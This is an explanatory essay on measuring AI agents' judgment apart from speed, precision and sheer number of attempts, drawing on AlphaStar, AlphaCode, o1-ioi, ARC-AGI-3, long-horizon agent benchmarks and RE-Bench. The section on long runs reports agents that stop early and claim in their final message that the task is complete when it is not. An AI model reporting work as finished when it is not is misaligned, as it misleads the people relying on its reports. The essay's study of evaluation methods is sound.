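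Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers several explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, or it may have needed more training. Agents with about the same amount of training had lost 94% of their league games against the ones that beat MaNa. Every version may also have had the same weakness, which MaNa needed six games to find. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training mattered most. The camera is a less convincing explanation, though, because the camera version was almost as strong as the version without one on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. The leaderboard's other agents may never have tried MaNa's trick. Under any of these explanations, sending units that can't hit the target is a bad decision, and faster execution would not fix it.

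### How an average hid the bursts

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 and 678 for its opponents MaNa and TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won because of "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making", not because of its click rate, reaction time or view of the map.

These averages were a poor basis for that conclusion. Keyboard settings that repeat commands very rapidly inflated TLO's figure. DeepMind said so in a note added five days after the broadcast, and also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

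Averages also hide bursts because decisive battles are short. Suppose an agent plays at 150 APM for nine and a half minutes and at 600 APM for a 30-second battle. Its average over the ten minutes is 172.5 APM, well below that of a person who plays at a steady 250 APM, even though the agent is more than twice as fast during the battle.

DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's peak action rate as well. Irpan gives the limits as 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allows 50 actions, and an agent could in principle take all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM. Viewers saw AlphaStar's APM reach 900 and even 1,500 on screen, but the on-screen counter counts some commands more than once, so these figures aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's limits.

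Korzekwa checked the replays to see what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game, MaNa had the higher five-second peak, 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between a group of workers and the main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in a battle that probably won it the game.

Korzekwa then compared the five MaNa games with 15 games between professionals. In combat, the professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM. After setting aside repeated clicks and routine production orders, Korzekwa found no clear case of a human exceeding about 450 in a fight. One professional won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar's lowest peak in a win over MaNa was just under 500, and on six occasions it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds.

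Korzekwa was not an expert player, judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and used software that misplaced some events by a few seconds. Even so, the gap is large enough to make DeepMind's explanation hard to accept. Korzekwa concluded that speed substantially influenced the result and was probably the main reason AlphaStar won. MaNa also attributed the wins to mechanics, the players' word for speed and control, when he answered questions online after the broadcast.

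Speed alone can't have been enough, however. Choi (2020), in *AlphaStar*, notes that some earlier StarCraft programs issued tens of thousands of distinct actions a minute and still could not beat strong casual players. Irpan also points out that micro involves constant decisions about when to advance and retreat, and that AlphaStar made these well. Most likely, AlphaStar had decent strategy and very good tactical judgment, and its superhuman bursts turned close or losing fights into wins.

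### Pietikäinen's argument about imitation

Soon after the matches, Aleksi Pietikäinen published an essay suggesting why AlphaStar's limits were so generous. Professionals click far more than they need to, partly to keep their hands warm, and an agent that learns by copying them also learns the useless clicks. Under a tight cap, these clicks would use up much of the agent's allowance and leave too few actions for trying out new tactics in training. Pietikäinen suggested that DeepMind had loosened the cap to work around this weakness of imitation learning, and that AlphaStar then used the extra actions for useful clicks in battle, at superhuman speed.

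In response to the general complaint about AlphaStar's speed, DeepMind's team said they had based its limits on human statistics and consulted professionals. They also said that AlphaStar made many useless clicks, so its raw APM overstated its real speed.

This reply exposes a tension in Pietikäinen's argument. AlphaStar's high APM gave it much of an advantage only if most of its clicks in battle were useful. But in that case it had learned to stop wasting clicks when it mattered, so it's less obvious why it still needed a loose cap. The argument could still work if wasted clicks were a problem early in training and DeepMind never tightened the cap afterwards, but the matches alone can't confirm that guess.

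The version that DeepMind released later in 2019 is a better test of whether an agent needs superhuman bursts of speed to get past the limits of imitation. It also started from imitation, and it still became very strong under a tighter cap on its actions, so the bursts were evidently not essential. They may still have been a shortcut for the January version.

### The version with a tighter cap

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe new limits that allowed AlphaStar at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Each AlphaStar action covers more than a click because it combines choosing the units, the command and the target. DeepMind says the game's own counter can record each one as up to three actions, so 22 in five seconds can register as 792 actions per minute (APM), and the reading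 can be higher over shorter periods. Camera movements also counted toward AlphaStar's limit, although the game doesn't count them.

AlphaStar had two sources of delay. It took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and send a command. It also chose in advance when to observe the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds later. It could therefore miss an event that happened just after one observation until the next.

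DeepMind entered this version anonymously in Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking system, against players who had agreed to take part in the experiment. After 30 games with each of the three races, its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. That put it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players in Europe.

AlphaStar was also slower than its opponents in actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of speed. It averaged between 200 and 259 APM, depending on the race, while the humans averaged between 234 and 317. Its highest APM with any race was 1,192, compared with 4,199 for the humans.

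TLO's rating was about 6,336, slightly above AlphaStar's best. The January agents had beaten TLO 5–0, but the two results aren't a controlled test of whether the tighter cap made AlphaStar much weaker. TLO was playing a second-choice race in the January games, and the January agents had specialised in a single race and map.

TLO thought the cap had improved AlphaStar's strategy. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO describes the earlier style as "a little bit degenerate", often favouring a single unit and one perfectly executed attack. Play became more varied soon after the restrictions came in. TLO had watched the agent develop, which makes this testimony useful, but was also a consultant on the project and an author of the paper. DeepMind had also reworked the league to include agents that searched for the main agents' weaknesses, and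 trained for 44 days instead of 14. Some of the variety may have come from those changes.

Players still found strange weaknesses in AlphaStar. Korzekwa reviewed online games whose players believed they had faced it, and saw it trap itself inside its own base, crowd its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stick with tactics that weren't working. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that TLO had seen it blow up its own units. MaNa approved of the new limits but could still spot weaknesses. Commenters on Korzekwa's article complained that the online agents rarely scouted and did not switch unit types mid-game. The games players identified may have included earlier versions, so some of these faults may not apply to the final one. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, studied replays of the final version and found that unfamiliar tactics could still beat it.

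AlphaStar could earn a Grandmaster rating despite these faults. Most opponents didn't know they were playing a machine and had little chance to learn its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that games played under these conditions don't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. The cap removed much of its speed advantage, but the rating mostly measures how well AlphaStar played against strangers using familiar strategies.

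### Capping an agent before or after it learns

An evaluator can apply a cap to a finished agent or train a new agent under the cap. Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the win rate of an agent that trained under cap *a* and plays under cap *b*. Suppose an agent trained and tested under a loose cap wins 80% of its games, the same agent wins 30% when someone tightens the cap, and a new agent trained under the tight cap wins 65%:

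- The loss for the finished agent is *V*(loose, loose) − *V*(loose, tight) = 50 points.
- The loss after retraining is *V*(loose, loose) − *V*(tight, tight) = 15 points.

The 50-point loss measures how much this particular agent depends on speed, which matters to someone who plans to use the existing agent in a slower setting. Someone deciding whether to build a slower agent needs the 15-point loss, which measures how much worse the training method does when speed is limited. The 35-point difference comes from learning to play differently.

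Vinyals and colleagues ran both kinds of test. For the finished-agent test, they had a version of AlphaStar trained only to imitate humans play itself under different action limits, from no actions up to twice its normal allowance. The limit they chose did not affect its performance. This shows that the limit leaves room for human-like play, but not how much the final AlphaStar depended on speed, because an agent that only imitates people has had no chance to learn what superhuman speed is good for.

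Vinyals and colleagues also trained new agents under a range of limits, using one map, one race and a shorter training run. They rated each agent against a fixed group of opponents, and Choi says that each rating used 11,000 full games. Agents trained under much tighter limits were significantly weaker. Surprisingly, agents trained under looser limits were weaker too. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training refining micro instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

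Extra speed can't make the best possible agent worse, because an agent can always leave some of its allowance unused. The drop at higher limits must therefore come from what the agents learned or how the researchers tested them. Perhaps the faster agents had practised against equally fast copies of themselves and were less prepared for slower opponents. If the researchers' own explanation is right, an execution advantage can both hide weak judgment and stop an agent from improving it. That would support TLO's impression, although one experiment with a tentative explanation is weak evidence.

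Before these results came out, Irpan predicted that AlphaStar's existing strategies would falter under a tighter cap, but that training would find new ones that worked. Irpan gave it a more than 50% chance of beating any professional within a year, even with bursts limited to 700 APM.

Limiting an agent's action rate after training can make its judgment look worse than it is. If the limit simply discards extra commands, it may cancel the retreat in a planned attack and retreat, making the agent look reckless. An agent that can't tell how many actions it has left also can't save them for the most important moments. A person who has to play slowly at least knows about the restriction. A fairer test would show the agent how many actions it has left and give it practice games under the limit, while the evaluator records how quickly it adapts.

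Results from agents trained under a cap can mislead. An agent may do poorly only because its developers stopped training too early or because the method explores badly, and it may do well because it found an execution advantage that the cap still allows. The January agents, for example, had learned to act slowly in quiet periods and save their allowance for battle. This was clever and showed some judgment, but it defeated the purpose of the cap.

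AlphaStar's final agent trained under one of its limits but encountered another, a 110-millisecond processing delay, only when it played people in real time. Anyone who reports a result "under human-like limits" should say when the agent first encountered each limit.

The choice of cap also determines what task is tested. Choi gives the example of chess, which becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search if a program has unlimited time. If it has only a microsecond, the main challenge is writing efficient code, and the program can do little planning. Testing an agent at several caps is therefore more informative than picking one, because it shows where the agent's choices begin to fail and whether they change.

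### What a limit on rate leaves alone

Humans waste many of their actions, so equal actions per minute (APM) does not mean equal control. StarCraft II also reports effective APM, which leaves out commands that change nothing, such as clicking again on a unit that is already selected. Liu compared the final Protoss version of AlphaStar with the human opponents it played online.

| Average per minute | AlphaStar | Human opponents |
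|---|---|---|
| All actions | 200 | 247 |
| Effective actions | 182 | 154 |
| Effective actions other than camera moves | 124 | 78 |

About 91% of AlphaStar's actions were effective, compared with 62% for its opponents. It made fewer actions overall, but its number of effective actions was 58% higher once camera moves are excluded. At one moment in a game that Liu describes, the human was making 461 actions per minute, of which 48 were effective, and AlphaStar was making 221, all of them effective. Liu proposes capping effective actions instead of total actions, for instance at 15 in any five seconds.

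A cap on effective actions would be better than a cap on all actions, although "effective" only means that a command does something. An order to march into an ambush still counts as effective. Counting effective actions therefore measures execution more accurately, but it does not measure whether the player chose well.

Precision is a separate advantage from speed. To save a wounded unit, a human has to find it in a crowd, click on it without hitting its neighbour, and then move the mouse again to choose a destination. AlphaStar received a list of units and could pick one directly. Liu argues that many of AlphaStar's decisions relied on this precision, including attacks that would have been too risky without near-perfect control.

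Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's interface was not identical to a human's. AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map, and it could target locations outside the camera's view more accurately than a person. Within the view it was less accurate, because it had to choose points on a coarse grid. They say that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its extra abilities, and cite TLO, who found its control excellent but not superhuman. TLO's impression is compatible with Liu's counts, because an agent that rarely wastes an action can gain a large advantage even if no single action looks impossible.

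An evaluator could limit precision by adding a random error to each click, much like the σ in the darts model. If the error follows a bell curve with spread σ in each direction, a click aimed at the centre of a round unit of radius *r* hits it with probability

1 − exp(−*r*² / 2σ²).

When σ is half the unit's radius, a click hits 86% of the time. That hardly matters for a player who is placing a building and can try again, but a manoeuvre that needs ten accurate clicks in a row would succeed only about 23% of the time. Adding this error would therefore hurt a strategy built on perfect Stalker control much more than one built on a strong economy, and an agent with good judgment should switch from the first to the second as σ increases. Evaluators would need to measure σ in real players under pressure, since people click less accurately when they hurry.

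### Reaction delays in other games

OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the five-against-five game Dota 2, shows that a realistic reaction time can still give an unrealistic advantage. Irpan reports that its developers gave the reaction time as 250 milliseconds, which is within human limits. In a public showcase, one human player chose Axe, a character who jumps next to opponents and forces them to attack him. Whenever Axe jumped into range, OpenAI Five immediately disabled him with a spell, so the strategy never worked. A good player might manage this once or twice, but nobody would expect it every time, because human reactions vary and people get distracted. An agent with a human's average delay but no lapses of attention therefore still has an execution advantage. The showcase is only an anecdote, and it gives no estimate of how many extra games the advantage won.

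OpenAI Five also had advantages that a delay didn't affect. Choi notes that the agents shared everything they observed and used scripts for some high-level actions. Human teammates have to tell one another what they see, which takes time and sometimes leads to mistakes.

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents played a team game in the first-person shooter Quake III Arena, where quick reactions and good aim are advantages. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) reduced the aiming accuracy of already trained agents to roughly human level, and separately trained new agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second. In both tests, the agents still won more often than people. The two tests together are better evidence than either alone, because the first shows what existing agents could do without their superior aim and the second shows what agents could learn without superhuman reactions. Neither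 test shows how the agents would have performed with both handicaps at once.

Sony's developers added similar delays to their racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (2022), and found that it still beat human times in solo time trials. Quick reactions were therefore not essential to its speed around a track. But a time trial has no opponents and involves little strategy, so the result is better evidence of Sophy's ability to control a car smoothly with a delay than of its judgment in a race.

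In some recent agents, a language model makes only the high-level choices and a script controls the units, which avoids the problem of speed. Other agents may soon face it again. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI, should play League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2, under human limits on sight, latency and click rate. It is unclear whether the match has taken place. The limit on sight would go further than AlphaStar's camera, because AlphaStar still received lists of units. But a limit on click rate would have to cover short bursts as well as averages, and none of the proposed limits covers click accuracy. It would also matter whether Grok had trained under the limits.

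## Experiments that vary the number and length of attempts

A speed cap limits how fast an agent acts. An evaluator can also set an *attempt budget*, which limits the tries, actions, tokens or hours the agent may use on a task. If the agent succeeds because of persistence, its score should fall sharply when the budget shrinks.

Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so it succeeds at least once with probability

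1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An agent that is right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 100 independent tries. An agent that is right half the time has a 96.9% chance in five. Someone who saw only those two percentages would rank the first agent slightly higher, although each of its answers is a tenth as likely to be right.

These figures assume a perfect checker. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and that the agent submits the first answer that passes. On each try, the first agent has a 5% chance of producing a right answer and a 9.5% chance (10% of 95%) of producing a wrong answer that passes. Its first accepted answer is therefore right with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or 34%. For the second agent, the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. These probabilities don't depend on the number of tries,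 so the first agent can't get above 34% however many tries it makes.

The retry formula also assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. If an agent that is "right 5% of the time" always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, its score stays at 5% even after 100 tries. Most agents fall between these two cases, so evaluators have to measure how much retries help instead of calculating it from the single-try score.

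### Sampling and selection in programming

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, relied on making many attempts at each problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how it wrote up to a million programs per problem and ran them on the example tests in the problem statement. About 99% failed, but tens of thousands could remain. A second model then generated more test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group and stopping after ten submissions. Programs from the largest groups were the most likely to be correct, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways.

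In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode finished in the top 54.3% on average, slightly below the middle. On a separate set of problems, increasing the number of samples per problem from 1,000 to a million raised its solve rate from 21.0% to 34.2%. Larger models generally gained more from each increase, which suggests that extra samples help more when the model is already good.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, split the benefit of repeated sampling into two parts. *Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, and *precision* is how reliably anyone can pick out the right sample. Coverage is the same as pass@k when a test decides what is right. To estimate it, the researchers generated *N* samples for each problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random draw of *k* samples would include at least one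 of them:

1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two of ten samples are right, a draw of five includes a right one 78% of the time.

On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. If all the bugs had been equally hard for DeepSeek's model, 25 attempts would have fixed about 99% of them, according to the retry formula. The real result was much lower because some bugs were easy for the model and it could rarely or never fix many others.

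The bug-fixing task came with tests that could check the model's answers. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems where the final answer had to be chosen without such a checker. When they increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000, coverage for a small Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing the answer by majority voting and by another model's scores, but the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. At least one sample was nearly always right, but these methods often failed to select it.

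Even when tests are available, their results can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. They also checked 122 contest problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected some solutions known to be correct.

Wrongly accepted answers do more damage than wrongly rejected ones, because an agent can respond to a rejection by trying again. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this damage by running more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Weaker models' programs failed the second set more often. For some models, even an unlimited number of tries could not match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers.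 It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

In the example with the two invented agents, the share of accepted answers that are right stays the same regardless of the number of tries. Stroebl and colleagues found that this share often falls as the number of tries increases. Easy tasks pass within a few tries, and the hard ones that remain are more likely to produce a wrong answer that is accepted. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

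By the same reasoning, the first invented agent is worth using only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The second is worth using until the harm is ten times the good. An agent with weak judgment may therefore be fine for generating ideas that someone will check, but useless for writing security software.

Stroebl and colleagues used short programming exercises and models that are now old, and a minority of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. Newer models will produce different numbers, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any agent whose checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

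### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

OpenAI varied the number of submissions at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1-ioi, a model trained for the contest, competed under the same rules as the students, with up to 50 submissions per problem and ten hours to compete. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem. An elaborate procedure then grouped the programs by behaviour, scored them and selected which to submit. OpenAI later gave the same problems to a newer model, o3.

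| System and method of selection | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random selection | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, elaborate selection | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, simple selection | 50 | 396 |

With 50 submissions, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the field, and with 10,000 it scored 362, which would have won gold (about 360 points). The contest marks every submission and keeps the best result for each part of a problem, so an agent that can submit everything doesn't have to choose among its solutions. The 149-point difference therefore measures how much good work o1-ioi had produced but could not identify.

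o3 won gold within the normal limit, and its selection method was crude. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The model had learned to do some of its own checking, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a fast one. Better checking within each attempt probably replaced some of the elaborate selection. We can't tell how much, because o3 had also had far more training and may just have written better programs.

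More attempts still help newer models. On the 2025 Olympiad problems, the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) scored 439 points, enough for gold, when limited to 2,000 generated programs, and 508 when limited to 5,000. It also received the official verdicts on its earlier submissions, so some of its later attempts were corrections rather than fresh guesses.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Researchers can run a similar test on board-game programs by removing their search. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search to explore many continuations before choosing a move. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver and colleagues also tested the network alone by having it play whichever move it rated highest.

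The full program, which used search, had a rating of 5,185, and the network alone had 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four, so the network alone, more than 2,000 points behind, would almost never win. It was still a very good player, with a rating close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

Search happens before the program commits to a move, so it counts as judgment. Removing search separates quick judgment from careful calculation, which helps predict how an agent will do when it has no time to calculate or can't simulate the consequences of its choices. A Go program has the exact rules and can determine who won any finished game, but an agent choosing a company's next product has no such simulator.

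AlphaGo Zero's network learned partly by predicting the moves its search had chosen, so attempts made during training led to better first choices later. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers train many reasoning models in a related way, by generating answers and keeping those that pass a checker. Massive sampling can therefore improve an agent's judgment as well as make up for its weaknesses. But if the checker is faulty, the model also learns from wrong answers that passed.

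### Why longer runs often add little

A higher iteration limit helps only if an agent uses the extra time well. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) doubled a single agent's limit from 100 to 200 iterations on two kinds of long task, building Python libraries and reproducing research papers. Across three models, the gains were small, and the score fell in two of the six comparisons. Under the 100-iteration limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had used an average of only 67 iterations on the paper tasks, so many of its runs had probably stopped before reaching the limit.

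Dividing the work among a manager and several engineers, all of them AI agents, helped much more. On the research papers, MiniMax 2.5's score rose from 10.5% to 36.1%, although the team cost more than twice as much to run as the single agent. Results also depended on which files the manager assigned. In one attempt at the minitorch library, the manager gave an engineer a file that was critical for passing the tests, and the team passed 34.3% of them. In another, it never assigned that file, and the team passed 8.7%, about half as many as a single agent. Two runs can't establish a general rule, but they show how a team can spend its effort on the wrong parts of a task.

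*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why long runs end. AutoLab has research-engineering tasks with budgets of two to twelve hours. In 66% of the 665 AutoLab runs, the agent decided to stop, typically after using about a third of its time. FrontierSWE has software tasks with a 20-hour limit, and 77% of its 724 runs ended before the deadline.

The agents usually stopped after a submission, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, only 26% of these final submissions set a new best, compared with 47% of the other submissions in the same runs. In 87% of the cases where an agent chose to stop, it claimed in its last message that the task was complete. Agents checked the clock in only about one run in ten.

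Many of these agents stopped too soon. Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with runs by the same model on the same task that were still going and had similar scores at that point. By the deadline, the continuing runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

Because both benchmarks grade intermediate work, the researchers could use the recorded runs to test different policies. One policy started a new run whenever the agent quit early and kept the best result from any run. It raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE without going over the original time limit. The gain came from using time that the agents had left unspent. Restarting an agent that was still working usually did harm:

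- Giving its remaining time to a new run after 10% of the budget cost 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE.
- Adding a rule to restart after a long stretch without improvement cost 4.6 and 11.5 points, compared with restarting only when the agent quit.

A long stretch without improvement was a poor reason to stop. It meant that the next improvement was less likely to come soon, but not that it would be smaller. Its size depended mainly on how far the run was behind what others had achieved on the same task. A policy that used this gap to decide when to stop beat the best simple policies by 5.9 and 5.4 points, while using half the time budget on average. But it works best when other models have already attempted the task, which won't be true of most one-off projects.

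These results come from rearranging recorded runs. Nobody told the stopped agents to continue, and an agent might behave differently if it knew it had less time. The size of the gains is therefore less certain than the finding that agents often quit early.

Early stopping also changes how models rank. On AutoLab, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked sixth and seventh of seven models by gain relative to the time allowed, but first and second by gain relative to the time they actually worked. The second measure favours models that quit early, because progress is usually fastest at the start. Even so, the two ranked first and third when the researchers compared all the models over the same early period. Here, poor judgment about when to stop made productive agents look worse than they were, which is the opposite of persistence hiding poor choices.

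If the agents do use all their time, it may not matter much how they divide it. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave the same model 24 hours to work on machine-learning competitions under several search strategies. One kept improving the latest solution, one improved the best so far, one balanced improvement with exploration, and one started over every time. No strategy was significantly better than another. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points, with an uncertainty range from −1.4 to 6.6. Simple and elaborate strategies also nearly tied in FML-bench.

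When the agent started afresh, the solution it picked as its best was 6.8 percentile points below the best one it had made, a gap that the average does not show. For an agent that worked in one continuous session, the gap was only 1.9 points, perhaps because it tested all its solutions in the same way. That agent also won the most medals. The researchers' program prompted it to carry on whenever it paused, which kept it from stopping early.

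Running three such sessions at once raised the average percentile of the best solution from 69.3 to 71.8. The average for the solution the agent picked rose from 66.5 to 67.8, which could easily be chance. As with the mathematics problems two years earlier, extra attempts did more to improve the best answer than to help the agent recognise it.

### Charging for every action

Unlike most benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, penalises an agent for trying things that fail. It consists of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official testing and 55 private ones for a competition.

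An agent has to complete a level to score on it, and it loses points if it uses more actions than the human baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes a larger number *a*, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% of the marks, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize counts only commands that affect the game, so reasoning and using other tools don't add to an agent's total. The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's more recent analysis uses the median among players who completed the level, which is an easier standard.

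In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. There, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with preserved reasoning, and that the winner of the separate competition for offline systems scored 72.56%.

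ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, because even a successful program might need much more trial and error. Brute-force programs still do, but extensive trial and error can't explain Astra's result. The result is good evidence that a current agent can make excellent choices in unfamiliar games, at least when the rules are fixed and the goal is definite.

A low score is harder to interpret. Preserving Astra's reasoning added 37 points without changing the model or the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. So an agent that would choose well with a better memory can waste actions because it has forgotten what it learned. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than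 planning. If that is right, some agents may be misreading the grid.

The total number of actions also combines *exploration* (finding out how a game works) and *execution* (using that knowledge to reach the goal), which ARC Prize treats as distinct. An agent that explores sensibly but then makes clumsy moves can have the same total as one that explores badly and then executes perfectly. Evaluators would need to look at each agent's moves to tell them apart.

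Because thinking doesn't count as an action, an agent can also move its trial and error out of the game. In another set-up that allowed Astra to run code, it built models of the games and wrote its own search programs, including one for solving mazes. A system called Retrodict, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, has to check each theory about the rules against its record of the game before it takes another action. This is sensible when the number of actions matters, and like AlphaGo Zero's search, it counts as judgment. But it is expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, an average of about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

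### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work.

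This is the best counterexample to the idea that massive sampling produces only shallow or fragile successes. A proof checker rejects wrong proofs of the statement it is given, so Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply. Someone who wants the theorem needs only one correct proof, even if thousands of other attempts were hopeless, and has no reason to care about the agents' average judgment.

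A simplified calculation shows how much judgment such a search can replace. Suppose a proof requires 20 successive decisions, each with ten plausible options, only one of which works, and an agent can't tell whether it chose correctly until the end. To have an even chance of finding the proof in a single attempt, an agent must choose correctly 97% of the time at each decision. If 10,000 agents each try one complete route a minute for 88 hours, they make about 53 million attempts, and they need to choose correctly only 40% of the time for an even chance that at least one finds the proof.

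An agent that must be right 40% of the time needs far less judgment than one that must be right 97% of the time. But agents that guessed at random would be right 10% of the time, and their chance of finding the proof would be less than one in a trillion. Large numbers of attempts can make up for unreliable judgment on a long problem, but not for an almost complete lack of judgment.

Breaking the problem into parts helps far more than adding agents does. If a checker could confirm each decision before the next one, even random guessing would take only about ten tries per decision, or 200 in total. Mathematicians often break up proofs this way, by proving smaller results called lemmas. The difficulty is choosing lemmas that lead to the theorem. A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is useful, so a person or agent still has to make that choice.

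Directing the search requires other choices of this sort. Someone has to pick a version of the problem to attack. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows a solution with an outside force, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. During the search, the agents or the people in charge have to divide effort among approaches, decide which partial results to build on, and drop approaches that aren't making progress.

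The origin of one of the most important choices, the method, is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had help choosing the method, and their achievement was mainly to make it work. If OpenAI is right, the judgment behind that choice came from its own agents or staff.

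The number of agents and hours is the same on either account, so we can't tell from it who supplied the judgment. OpenAI could use a component swap to test how much the method mattered, giving it to 100 agents and withholding it from 10,000 others, with a model that had never seen the proof. If the 100 succeeded and the 10,000 failed, choosing the method would have helped more than a hundredfold increase in attempts.

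## Coding contests between agents and people

We can also learn what an agent's success depends on by giving it the same scored task as skilled people. Coding contests are useful for this because they remove one execution advantage, speed of play. If a person and an agent each write a program to steer a tank, both programs run at machine speed, so the contestants' own reaction speed doesn't matter. But the agent can still write and test programs much faster than a person, and it doesn't get tired.

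### RE-Bench and the value of extra hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench in 2024. It has seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a training script run faster without changing its behaviour, or writing a fast routine for a graphics chip. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, two leading models of the time.

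When each side had two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but METR noticed that the agents often stuck with wrong assumptions and had trouble building on their earlier progress.

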